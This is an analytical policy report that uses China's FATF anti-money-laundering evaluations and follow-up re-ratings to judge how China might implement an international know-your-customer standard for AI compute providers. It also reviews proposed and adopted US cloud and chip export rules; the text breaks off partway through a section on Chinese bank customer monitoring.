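# China's record in FATF anti-money-laundering evaluations as a guide to cooperation on compute reporting

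## What FATF measures and what a compute customer standard would ask

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Group of Seven founded it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. Members agree to require their banks to identify customers, find out who really owns the companies they deal with, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a national office. Members also send experts to one another's countries to check whether these rules are followed. Bankers call the checks on customers "know your customer", or KYC.

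Since 2023 researchers and the US government have proposed similar duties for compute providers, the companies that supply large-scale computing capacity, such as cloud and data-centre operators. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers find impractical to own. Providers bill for use, so they know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a government could require them to find out who the customer is. Under a compute customer standard, a common international version of such a rule, providers in every participating country would identify large customers, keep records and report specified uses to their own government, and the governments would share what they learned.

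No compute customer standard exists yet, so there is no record of how Chinese authorities would run one. The nearest thing to a track record is probably China's conduct under know-your-customer rules in finance, where foreign assessors have examined the country's system requirement by requirement. Finance may be a poor guide in places, since governments have different reasons for secrecy about money and about advanced computing.

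### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF writes its standards as 40 Recommendations, which each member has to turn into domestic law. They range from the definition of the money-laundering offence to extradition. The ones relevant to a comparison with computing cover customer due diligence, record-keeping, suspicious transaction reports, supervision and the financial intelligence unit. Customer due diligence means identifying a customer, verifying the identity, understanding the purpose of the business and monitoring it. The financial intelligence unit is the national office that receives suspicious transaction reports, analyses them and exchanges information with foreign counterparts. FATF periodically reviews each member's performance in a mutual evaluation. Under its procedures for the current round (FATF 2022), it aims to leave five to eleven years between reviews.

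Each FATF evaluation grades a country separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors decide whether the country has the statutes, regulations and institutions needed for each Recommendation, and rate it compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor shortcomings), partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings). For effectiveness, they rate 11 outcomes, such as whether banks apply preventive measures in practice, as high, substantial, moderate or low. They rate these outcomes by judgement rather than by checklist, and what they expect depends on the risks the country faces, so a financial centre and a small farming economy can do the same things and receive different grades.

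For years FATF looked mostly at what laws a country had. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, which describes the process, says effectiveness is now the main component because experience showed that having laws was not enough. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* likewise says that sound laws are important, but that it is "even more important" that they deliver results.

China's last evaluation shows how far the two marks can diverge. In the ratings published with FATF's *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), the country's law on customer due diligence was rated largely compliant and its law on record-keeping fully compliant. But China was rated low, the bottom grade, on the outcome for preventive measures, which measures whether businesses carry out those duties. The gap is partly due to scope. The due-diligence Recommendation covers financial institutions,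 while the outcome also covers lawyers, estate agents, precious-metal dealers and similar businesses, and FATF told China to extend the duties to them. But the assessors also found that financial institutions did not sufficiently understand their own risks, so they too account for part of the low mark.

A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF's president appoints the assessors, and the country has no say in the choice. International Monetary Fund staff led the team for China's 2019 evaluation. The country sends in its laws, and the assessors spend about four months reviewing them, longer if they need translations, before drafting ratings for all 40 Recommendations. They then decide which areas to examine more closely and visit the country. During the visit, the country bears the burden of proof, so its officials have to produce evidence that the system works. Afterwards the country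 can comment on the draft and meet the assessors, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. The report then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members that FATF holds three times a year. The plenary can overrule a draft rating only by a consensus of the other members, and the country under review has no vote.

This makes a bad rating hard to change by lobbying. It also means that a low effectiveness rating can reflect either a system that works badly or officials who failed (or declined) to show the assessors that it works. When a government guards its files, outsiders cannot always tell which. The ratings also become outdated. China's describe the country as assessors found it in July 2018, and FATF's *Upcoming assessments* calendar gives June 2026 as the possible start of the next visit and February 2027 for the plenary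 discussion.

FATF cannot impose fines, so it relies first on follow-up, in which a country reports on what it has fixed. Countries with larger gaps go into enhanced follow-up and report more often. A follow-up report can raise a technical compliance rating once a new law is in force, so governments have an incentive to legislate early. Effectiveness is harder to improve through legislation alone, and China's follow-up reports have not reassessed it. For the current round, FATF added a roadmap of "key recommended actions" for each country and a scale for grading progress on them. It describes the purpose of the exercise as peer pressure.

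A country with serious deficiencies then gets a one-year observation period before any public listing. If it has not done enough by the end, FATF drafts an action plan with it, the government makes a high-level political commitment, and FATF adds the country to its "grey list". The country comes off the list after assessors visit again and the plenary agrees by consensus. FATF also has a harsher list of countries against which it calls for extra checks and countermeasures. In August 2023 those were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Much of the harm from listing comes from private banks, which treat customers from a listed country as riskier and more expensive to serve.

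### Customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the fullest early design for a compute customer standard in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. Washington had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and no American provider had to check who it was. They argued against simply banning such rentals, because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and switch it off, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. They modelled their scheme on know-your-customer rules in finance, and named FATF and the Egmont Group, the network through which most financial intelligence units exchange information, as the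 international bodies that support those rules.

The duties would fall on providers with enough chips to take a customer past a threshold, in practice a few large cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether to include firms that train models on their own machines. This matters because several of the largest developers, in both China and the United States, own data centres, and a rule about customers would not cover the training they do there.

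Egan and Heim set the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation, added up over time. Chips rent by the hour, so a provider already holds most of the figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a set of proposals for US export controls, gives the calculation:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

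If a customer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly what outside estimates give for training GPT-4. Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation, because a rented chip is billed the same whether it is working or idle. The proposal therefore has providers also use usage metrics and check the total against the hours they billed.

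GPT-4 was also one of the starting thresholds Egan and Heim suggested. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models. They expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring many more developers over a fixed threshold each year, so they wanted government and industry to review it regularly. Providers would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and complete the checks before a customer reached it. Egan and Heim thought borderline cases would be rare, because anyone who wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and most other customers never come close to the threshold.

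The identity check resembles opening a corporate bank account. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It then identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim borrow covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership. The provider records each owner's birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number, and verifies what it can against public registries. The customer also states what the computing is for and names anyone it will sublet to.

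That last statement is the hardest to verify. A bank sees the payment itself, but a compute provider would often see little more than the size of the bill. Cloud companies market their privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim would have providers infer what they can from outside signs, such as the type of cluster, how the chips are networked and the hours of use.

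Providers would keep records of the large allocations they granted or refused, and report some customers to the government. The literature proposes two kinds of report, which make different demands on a country. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, which requires no judgement. Egan and Heim propose reports based on risk. A provider would flag a customer whose funding is unclear, who wants far more computing than today's leading models need, or who has ties to a "country of concern". Most of the triggers they list are ties of this kind, because they were designing an American scheme mainly concerned with China. A standard that China might sign would need triggers that do not name it, but it could keep ones like unclear funding and unusually large requests for computing.

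Customers would try to get around any of this. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000, people split them into smaller ones. A developer could likewise split a training run across several providers and use shell companies to hide its identity. The obvious remedy is for providers to share information with each other. That may conflict with US antitrust law, though Egan and Heim point to official statements that allow companies to share information about cyber threats. *Near-Term Verification Methods* also concludes that its usage reports would probably need an information-sharing platform among providers.

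The other lesson they draw from finance is that reporting rules need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty.

### From a national scheme to an international one

Egan and Heim wanted the United States to start alone, then bring in partners, beginning with European countries and Japan, and build an intergovernmental organisation for compute controls modelled on FATF. Countries that did not cooperate would risk losing access to American chips. That threat is now weaker against China, since the United States already restricts chip exports there. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) drew on a different part of FATF's method, proposing an international organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions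 and leaves each state to regulate its own companies. States would refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that compute providers secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against customers who break them. The usage formula above comes from that paper.

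Later proposals have tied customer checks to agreements between states. The most sweeping, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have governments or an international regulator require identity checks above set thresholds, make providers log all access and report suspicious activity, and send inspectors to look at customer files, usage logs and system settings. Unverified users would get no computing above those thresholds.

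*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes another use for reports. If someone breaks an agreement in a rented data centre, an international verifier has to work out whether to blame the customer, the provider or a government. The provider and the host government are likely to notice the breach first. If they report it, suspicion falls on the customer; otherwise it falls on them. Under such an agreement, a country's readiness to volunteer information would be evidence of good faith. The verifier could escalate from requesting clarification to focused investigations, and then to a temporary pause of computing clusters and partial penalties.

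*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes identity and ownership checks in a survey of tools for regulation and treaty verification, and notes that these checks are limited because each provider has data only on its own business. A customer refused by one provider can divide the work among others, possibly in other countries, and nobody monitors machines that a company keeps on its own premises. Information exchange between national authorities would help with customers who cross borders, but it would not help with private machines unless governments extended the rule to them.

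Some researchers doubt that the checks would work even domestically. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that customer checks in the cloud conflict with privacy rules. The paper also notes that developers now get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and that it is uncertain whether dangerous use of this kind could be distinguished from ordinary heavy use. Egan and Heim excluded the running of finished models from their scheme, so a threshold based on training would miss such use.

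### The state of the law

No common compute customer standard is in force anywhere. The closest thing to a general customer rule is a US proposal that has been pending since 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The proposal would require US cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the check would extend to customers' beneficial owners.

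A provider would also report to the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The draft left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could exempt companies with good security practices. After an investigation, the Secretary could also restrict accounts from a whole foreign jurisdiction if enough people there used American cloud services for attacks, a penalty similar to FATF's listing of countries.

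Industry commenters on an earlier notice told the bureau that cloud companies collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, normally just an email address and a payment method. Some thought identity checks would be futile because capable attackers would get past them. Secrecy law can also obstruct reporting on customers in any country. In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objected to the 2024 text on legal grounds. According to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, providers would have to store payment details and the IP address, date and time of every visit to a foreign user's account, and hand over subscriber data that the Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

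The draft rule implemented two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one behind the AI-training reports. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still lists the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and there is no sign that it has been finalized or withdrawn.

Customer checks have entered US law through export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the text filed with the Federal Register is that the final recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese data centre that buys chips on those terms therefore takes on a duty under an American licence to check its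 customers.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and traces their ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

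The limit applies to capacity, not to operations added up over time. One Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips, which would need more than three years to finish the 90-day training run in the example above. The US rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. How the customer uses the chips can still matter. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier needs no licence under this provision if it reports the arrangement to the bureau and the data centre provides the computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products.

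The bureau's authority to issue the rule is open to question. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services, has not become law. The bureau is taking comments until 18 January 2027. It has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). FATF puts similar pressure on governments, but here the United States alone would decide which countries to target. The rule uses customer identity to keep Chinese companies out and does not set up any arrangement that China could join.

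### Six duties in finance and computing

A compute customer standard is still a composite of proposals, which are firmer about what providers would do than about what governments would owe one another. Egan and Heim leave the exchange of risk information to a future organisation. In finance, FATF's Recommendation 40 already covers this exchange, including both answering foreign requests and volunteering information. The table lists these two duties separately because a country can reliably answer requests but rarely volunteer information. The last column shows where assessors graded each duty in the fourth round of evaluations, which produced China's 2019 report.

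| Duty | In finance | In computing, as proposed | Where FATF grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the law | Put the 40 Recommendations into domestic law | Oblige compute providers to identify customers above a threshold, keep records and report | Technical compliance ratings |
| Identify the customer | The bank verifies identity, learns the purpose of the business and watches the account | The provider verifies the company and its stated purpose, and tracks its total computing | Recommendation 10; outcome 4 (preventive measures) |
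| Find the owner | The bank looks behind registered shareholders for the person in control | The provider does the same, and looks behind resellers and subtenants | Recommendations 10 and 24; outcome 5 (legal persons) |
| Supervise providers | A central bank or other supervisor inspects and penalises banks and other covered businesses | A national authority inspects customer files and usage logs, and penalises failures | Recommendations 26 to 28 and 35; outcome 3 (supervision) |
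| Answer foreign requests | The financial intelligence unit searches its records for a foreign counterpart and replies | The compute authority tells a counterpart who stands behind a customer and how much computing it used | Recommendation 40; outcome 2 (international cooperation) |
| Share without being asked | The unit sends intelligence that a counterpart has not requested | The authority warns a counterpart of a split training run or a suspected breach | Recommendation 40; outcome 2 (international cooperation) |

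## China's membership since 2007 and the laws it has changed

China passed its first Anti-Money Laundering Law in October 2006, when it was still an observer at FATF. Assessors arrived the following month for its first mutual evaluation. The law took effect in January 2007, and in June FATF admitted China as a full member. Candidates had to commit to the Recommendations and undergo an evaluation, but they did not need a clean result. FATF admitted China despite gaps in its system and required it to report on them until February 2012, when the members decided it had done enough and ended the follow-up.

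China put its basic anti-money-laundering law in place within months, when it wanted something from FATF, and then took nearly five years to fix the problems found in its first evaluation. Fixing those found in the second has taken longer.

### The 2018 visit and the critical report

A team led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) visited Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen from 9 to 27 July 2018 for the second evaluation. It interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions, according to *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures* (2019) by the People's Bank of China (PBC), the central bank and lead anti-money-laundering supervisor. The evaluation did not cover Hong Kong or Macau, which have their own legal systems.

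Chinese officials were still preparing for the evaluation when the FATF team arrived in July 2018. According to FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019), they completed their national risk assessment, which sets out where a government expects money laundering to occur, just before the visit. A People's Bank of China notice extended anti-money-laundering duties to all covered non-financial businesses (lawyers, estate agents, precious-metal dealers and others) from the month of the visit. This was too late to change what those businesses did before the team arrived, and the assessors found that they generally did not carry out the checks.

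The assessors praised the criminal law, the powers of the police and the coordination between departments. A joint conference of 23 government departments has steered anti-money-laundering policy since 2002, which helps explain how China can issue rules signed jointly by several ministries. The assessors were much more critical of the rules for businesses outside finance, on company ownership and on UN financial sanctions. They also criticised the lack of any rules on domestic "politically exposed persons", meaning a country's own senior officials, whose accounts banks are supposed to watch more closely. They considered this gap especially serious because corruption is a major source of criminal money in China and state-owned companies dominate the economy.

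On effectiveness, FATF rated China substantial on three of the 11 outcomes, moderate on four and low on four. It gave no high rating.

FATF published the assessment on 17 April 2019, and the IMF republished it that June as *People's Republic of China* (2019). The People's Bank of China (PBC) responded within a week. It conceded most of the main criticisms and promised to act on "appropriate" recommendations in the light of national conditions, but added that some "improperness is inevitable" because legal systems differ and the procedure has limits. Its summary was more favourable than the report. FATF had found that financial institutions had a satisfactory understanding of their obligations, which the PBC changed to a "full" understanding. The summary also omitted the finding that China lacked rules on domestic officials and the assessors' doubts about the independence of the financial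 intelligence unit. However, the PBC attached the report, so readers could compare the two.

Chinese authorities withheld information on terrorist financing from the assessors, saying it was confidential. FATF noted that they also supplied too little information to establish whether China was applying any of the UN financial sanctions related to Iran. The two omissions seem to have had different consequences. China still received a substantial rating for investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing, but a low one for sanctions against the financing of weapons proliferation. The missing evidence on Iran cannot have helped, since the burden of proof is on the country being assessed, but the gaps in the law might have led to the same rating anyway.

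In July 2019, less than three months after publication, Liu Xiangmin, a PBC official, began a one-year term as FATF president. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, worried in a memo that FATF's work would become politicised. There is little evidence of this in China's own ratings. FATF completed its first follow-up report on China in September 2020, just after Liu's term, using reviewers from Greece and the United Kingdom. They agreed to raise three ratings but refused to raise a fourth, and China stayed in enhanced follow-up. This only partly addresses FDD's concern, because a president could influence FATF's agenda or its treatment of other countries without affecting China's ratings.

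### Three sets of re-ratings

The table gives the number of Recommendations at each level of technical compliance. The first row is a count of the 2019 ratings as reprinted in the first follow-up report, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2020). The second and third follow-up reports have the same title and were published in 2021 and 2022.

| Report | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | Recommendations raised |
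|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 | |
| 2020 follow-up | 7 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 15, 26, 34 |
| 2021 follow-up | 9 | 22 | 3 | 6 | 3, 8, 16, 18, 29, 38 |
| 2022 follow-up | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 7, 24 |

The last row is the current one. Two of FATF's web pages can mislead readers about China's marks. The country page, *China*, still displayed the 2021 table in August 2026, and the page announcing the 2019 report shows better marks for Recommendations 22 to 25 than the assessors gave.

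In 2019 China fell short of "largely compliant" on 18 Recommendations. By the end of 2022 it had raised nine of them to that level. FATF expects countries to fix most or all of their technical deficiencies within three years of the evaluation, which for China meant February 2022. China missed that deadline, so FATF kept it in enhanced follow-up.

The PBC could make many of the quicker fixes by issuing rules. Online lending is the clearest case, and probably the closest to computing, because it was a fast-growing digital business that the Anti-Money Laundering Law did not cover. At the time of the 2018 visit, online lenders had no specific duties. By September 2020 the authorities had issued measures for internet finance companies and put the lenders under the supervision of the PBC and an industry association. FATF raised the rating on Recommendation 26 (supervision of financial institutions),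 though it noted that detailed rules for the industry were still missing. Similarly, payment companies had no explicit duty to train staff or audit their own controls until the PBC amended its supervision measures in 2021, after which FATF rated China fully compliant on internal controls.

The legislature could also act quickly when the change was narrow. In 2018 Chinese law did not treat laundering the proceeds of one's own crime as an offence. Courts convicted the launderer only of the underlying crime, on the principle that a serious offence absorbs a lesser one. FATF wanted a separate offence, and China created one by amending the Criminal Law in 2020, within two years of the plenary that adopted the criticism. Although the amendment changed a settled doctrine, it required no new paperwork from companies.

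China also improved its law on foreign requests to freeze and confiscate assets, and its rating rose from partially compliant to compliant in one step in 2021. China has an interest in being able to honour such requests because it sends its own. The People's Bank of China had singled out two campaigns, "Skynet" and "Fox Hunting", for recovering large criminal assets from abroad.

China met the standard on crypto-assets in a different way, by banning the business in 2017. FATF revised its assessment criteria in October 2019 to require countries to license and supervise companies that deal in virtual assets, but several of the new criteria did not apply to China because of the ban. From 2018 the authorities found and shut down 88 trading platforms and 85 platforms for initial coin offerings, in which a venture raises money by selling new tokens. The financial intelligence unit received 14,533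 suspicious transaction reports thought to involve virtual assets, but according to FATF they led to only a small number of referrals to the police. FATF still raised China's rating to largely compliant. A government could respond to a compute customer standard in the same way. If it banned some kinds of rental, such as rental to foreign customers, there would be no lawful customers of that kind to report on.

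FATF's published reasons do not always fully explain its re-ratings. In 2020 it refused to raise China's rating on Recommendation 29, which covers the financial intelligence unit. It welcomed a new computer platform that gave all parts of the unit access to reports from banks, but listed three remaining problems: the unit lacked the power to ask for additional information it needed, branch presidents still had to sign, and China had not applied unconditionally to join the Egmont Group. A year later FATF granted the upgrade, citing the same platform. It mentioned only the Egmont application as outstanding and did not say whether the other two problems had been solved. This is a reason not to put much weight on a single step in a technical rating.

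Administrative rules got China no higher than partially compliant on two FATF Recommendations about UN sanctions. FATF wanted a law that forbids everyone, not only banks, to make funds available to people on UN lists, and that takes effect without delay. In the spring of 2022, Chinese ministries issued detailed procedures for proposing names, removing them and unfreezing assets. Because of these procedures, FATF raised China's rating on Recommendation 7 (weapons proliferation) from non-compliant to partially compliant. It left Recommendation 6 (terrorism) at partially compliant because China still had no general prohibition.

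Nine Recommendations were still rated below largely compliant in 2022. FATF rated China non-compliant on four of them, all three on covered non-financial businesses and the one on trusts and similar arrangements. It rated China partially compliant on the other five, which concern the two sanctions regimes, company ownership, penalties and politically exposed persons. Reviewers did not re-examine the Recommendation on politically exposed persons in any of the three follow-ups, which assess the re-ratings a country asks for. The IMF's *Technical Note on Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2025) still recommended that China introduce requirements for domestic officials. The PBC could presumably narrow this gap by rule, as it did for online lenders, so the delay looks more like reluctance than lack of means. A compute standard could meet the same reluctance over customers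 that belong to the state or the armed forces.

None of the three follow-ups examined effectiveness. In 2020 FATF said a later follow-up would do so and might change the effectiveness ratings, but the 2021 and 2022 reports again covered only the law. The online-lending upgrade therefore shows that rules and a supervisor exist, but it isn't evidence of how lenders behave.

### The revised law and the 2026 sanctions rules

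Imposing duties on new classes of business required a revision of the Anti-Money Laundering Law, which began in 2020. In October 2021 FATF recorded that the revision was under way and would cover non-financial businesses. The PBC meanwhile assessed the risks in each of those sectors. The legislature passed the revised law in November 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, almost six years after the plenary adopted the evaluation. The IMF note urged the authorities to finish the revision swiftly. It was published later in 2025 but describes the position before the law passed.

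The revised law covers the non-financial businesses, raises the penalties for breaches, and strengthens the legal basis for requiring companies to report their beneficial owners. It also specifies how Chinese institutions must treat foreign governments' demands for records. FATF has not yet rated these changes.

In January 2026, the PBC and seven other departments, among them the foreign ministry and the ministries of public and state security, issued rules on "special preventive measures", the Chinese term for freezing assets and cutting off services. The rules took effect on 16 February. As Zhou and Ouyang (2026) describe them in *Latest AML rules to lift security*, everyone in China, individuals included, must immediately stop providing funds, assets or financial services to anyone on any of three lists, and to their agents and the entities they control. Financial institutions may not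 warn the target first, and no one may lift the measures without authorisation.

On paper, this supplies the general prohibition that FATF found missing in 2019 and again in 2022. It came seven years after the plenary's decision, and the assessors will have to judge whether it fully closes the gap.

The first list comes from China's counter-terrorism authorities and the second from UN Security Council resolutions. The third covers organisations and people that the PBC itself considers a high money-laundering risk, where failing to act could have serious consequences. So a rule that China adopted partly to meet an international standard also gives its central bank a domestic power to cut people off from money. Bai Wenxi of the China Enterprise Capital Union told Zhou and Ouyang that the rules would help China prepare for its next FATF evaluation, and the PBC had made that preparation one of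 its main tasks for 2026.

### The fifth round

The IMF will again lead China's evaluation in FATF's fifth round, the current cycle. FATF's members decided this in February 2025, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Second Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV* (2025).

Public sources do not make clear whether the site visit has taken place. FATF's calendar lists June 2026 only as a "possible" period, but the calendar has been reliable for other countries, so a visit to China in mid-2026 is likely. It listed visits to Canada and Türkiye for November 2025 and the plenary discussion for June 2026, and FATF (2026) announced that the June plenary had adopted both reports. In the most recent Chinese statement, a PBC official told a forum organised by Fudan University in November 2026 that 2026 was the year in which preparation for the evaluation entered its "sprint" stage,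 and spoke of a key moment for "meeting" the evaluation, as reported by 齐 (2026) in *央行反洗钱局：推动反洗钱落地见效，聚焦风险突出重点领域*. These remarks could have been made either before a visit or between a visit and the plenary in February 2027.

### How fast a compute rule might follow, and who could check it

If China agreed to a compute customer standard, how quickly it passed the domestic law would probably depend on how many people the law affected. China brought online lenders under supervision, and made self-laundering a crime, in roughly two years or less. It took almost six years to pass the revised law and seven to adopt a sanctions rule that binds everyone. A compute standard of the kind Egan and Heim describe would apply to a few large cloud companies, so it is closer to the online lending case. Two years or so seems a fair guess for a first set of rules, provided a ministry already has authority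 over the providers or quickly gets it. A version that also covered resellers, subtenants and companies training models on their own machines would be more like the cases that took six or seven years.

An approaching review seems to prompt Beijing to act. China passed its original anti-money-laundering law weeks before the assessors arrived, and it issued the 2018 risk assessment and the notice to non-financial businesses around the time of their next visit. The sanctions rules took effect four months before the visit tentatively scheduled for 2026. Between visits the pressure was mild, since FATF did little more than ask for reports, but the new round's roadmaps add deadlines. A compute agreement without a fixed review date would lack the feature most visibly associated with Chinese legislation.

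It is harder to say how much FATF caused these changes and how much it only affected their timing. China had its own reasons for much of this work. It wanted to recover fugitives' money, and it banned crypto trading two years before FATF wrote rules for it. It has not made the changes it had least domestic reason to want, such as closer checks on its own officials. This suggests that China would act quickly on a compute standard if its government also wanted to know who was renting large amounts of computing at home.

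China has been more open to outside reviewers than its reputation for secrecy might suggest. It let in an IMF-led team for nearly three weeks, accepted publication of a report with four low ratings, and then submitted its new laws to reviewers from Greece, the United Kingdom, Russia and Portugal. This was easier to accept because every FATF member undergoes the same review and China takes part in judging the others. An inspection regime that the United States designed for China alone would be harder for China to accept.

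The reviewers also saw what Chinese officials chose to bring them. The authorities still consider the national risk assessment too sensitive to publish, though they circulate it to selected institutions and the IMF was able to report its main conclusions. Similar confidentiality might work for totals of computing use, but the inspectors proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would need much more access. China's experience with FATF includes nothing so intrusive, and its handling of terrorist financing suggests that it would withhold files on any customer it considered a national security matter. Such withholding affected a small part of the FATF evaluation, but these customers could be a substantial share of the buyers of very large amounts of computing.

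## How Chinese banks identify and monitor customers

FATF's assessors examined how Chinese banks and other financial institutions dealt with customers in practice and found weaknesses at every step, from checking identities to reporting suspicious transactions. The institutions generally did better at checks where they could look up the answer than at judging what a customer was doing, and compute providers would have to do both.

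### The identity check

Chinese banks check identity cards against a national database of citizens that the PBC set up. Most institutions told the assessors that this worked well. But supervisors kept finding incomplete or outdated customer details and expired documents, and the press reported frequent use of stolen and fake identities.

The database itself was part of the problem. The authorities reported that it covered invalid cards as of April 2018, three months before the site visit. In March, the PBC had begun a pilot that required institutions to check for lost and stolen cards. Before the pilot, a stolen card could presumably pass because its name and number were real.

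Three commercial banks told the assessors that they had rejected 7,205 attempts to open accounts with false identity documents between January 2017 and mid-2018. One bank made 5,094 of those rejections, and one of the three had no figure for 2017. So the checks catch fraud, but nobody knows how many false identities got through, and three banks out of more than 4,000 are a small sample. Several institutions had added facial recognition, though some said they did not use it systematically and that it might miss some forgeries.

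The check is also less useful for customers who are not Chinese citizens or who do not appear in person. Some institutions, including banks, took no extra steps for non-residents or for offshore companies operating in free-trade zones. Insurers, payment companies and online lenders acknowledged difficulty identifying customers they never met. A cloud company's customers are mostly businesses that sign up remotely, so they are more like these harder cases than like ordinary depositors.

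A bank that cannot complete its checks on a customer is supposed to refuse the business. Most institutions did, but a few, including some banks, instead limited the customer's transactions or postponed part of the identification. A few also still held dormant anonymous accounts from before the law prohibited them, though they said they allowed no transactions on these.

### Purpose and risk

FATF found that financial institutions generally did not find out the purpose of a business relationship when it began. It traced the legal duty to do so to a 2018 PBC notice, issued at most seven months before the site visit ended.

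Grading customers by risk was a more established practice. In 2013 the PBC gave institutions a method for calculating a customer's risk grade, in which they assign values and weights to factors such as location, industry and financial products. Most institutions graded their customers and applied extra checks to the high-risk ones. But institutions applied the same extra checks whatever had made the customer risky. For example, a few banks appeared to examine customers from countries on FATF's lists the same way as high-risk domestic customers.

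This was partly because the banks took their view of risk from the government. They could name threats like illegal fundraising, underground banking and telecom fraud, drawing largely on the national risk assessment and the priorities of regulators and the police. They were much less able to say which parts of their own business criminals might use, and most institutions named only one high-risk category of customer, politically exposed persons. Training did not solve the problem. The 24 institutions under the PBC's direct supervision recorded 3.7 million attendances at training sessions in 2017, but the assessors thought that some institutions' programmes were too basic to improve the skills of key staff.

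A few banks had designed checks for particular risks. They looked for suspicious overseas cash withdrawals by checking how many accounts a person had opened and whether several customers shared a phone number or IP address. A compute provider could use the same checks to find a developer who had split a training run across several accounts.

### Monitoring and reporting

Most institutions used software to flag unusual transactions in real time. The indicators came mainly from PBC risk warnings, and in some cases the software vendor had preset them. The assessors found that, except at some banks, the indicators were too generic or incomplete to detect all unusual transactions. Some institutions, such as payment companies, did not use what they knew about customers when monitoring transactions, so their software could not distinguish a large transfer that was routine for a wholesaler from one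 that was unusual for a student.

If an institution decides that a transaction is suspicious, it files a suspicious transaction report with the China Anti-Money Laundering Monitoring and Analysis Center (CAMLMAC), the central part of the financial intelligence unit. If the link to crime is evident, or the transaction seriously threatens national security or social stability, the institution files a "key" report with the local branch of the PBC and sends CAMLMAC the same information.

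Institutions were unsure which kind of report to file, or whether to file at all. They told the assessors that they filed a key report only when they could identify the underlying crime. When they could not, some filed an ordinary report, while others wrote directly to the police and sent nothing to the financial intelligence unit. This standard is demanding because a bank has no access to police files and can rarely confirm that a crime has taken place. It also delays reporting. In cases that were not obvious, banks took an average of 10 to 15 days to report an unusual transaction after noticing it.

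Some payment companies froze a customer's transactions without explanation as soon as they filed a report, which could alert the customer to the report. A compute provider that suspended a training run when it filed a report would create the same problem.

The number of reports changed a great deal in the years before the visit:

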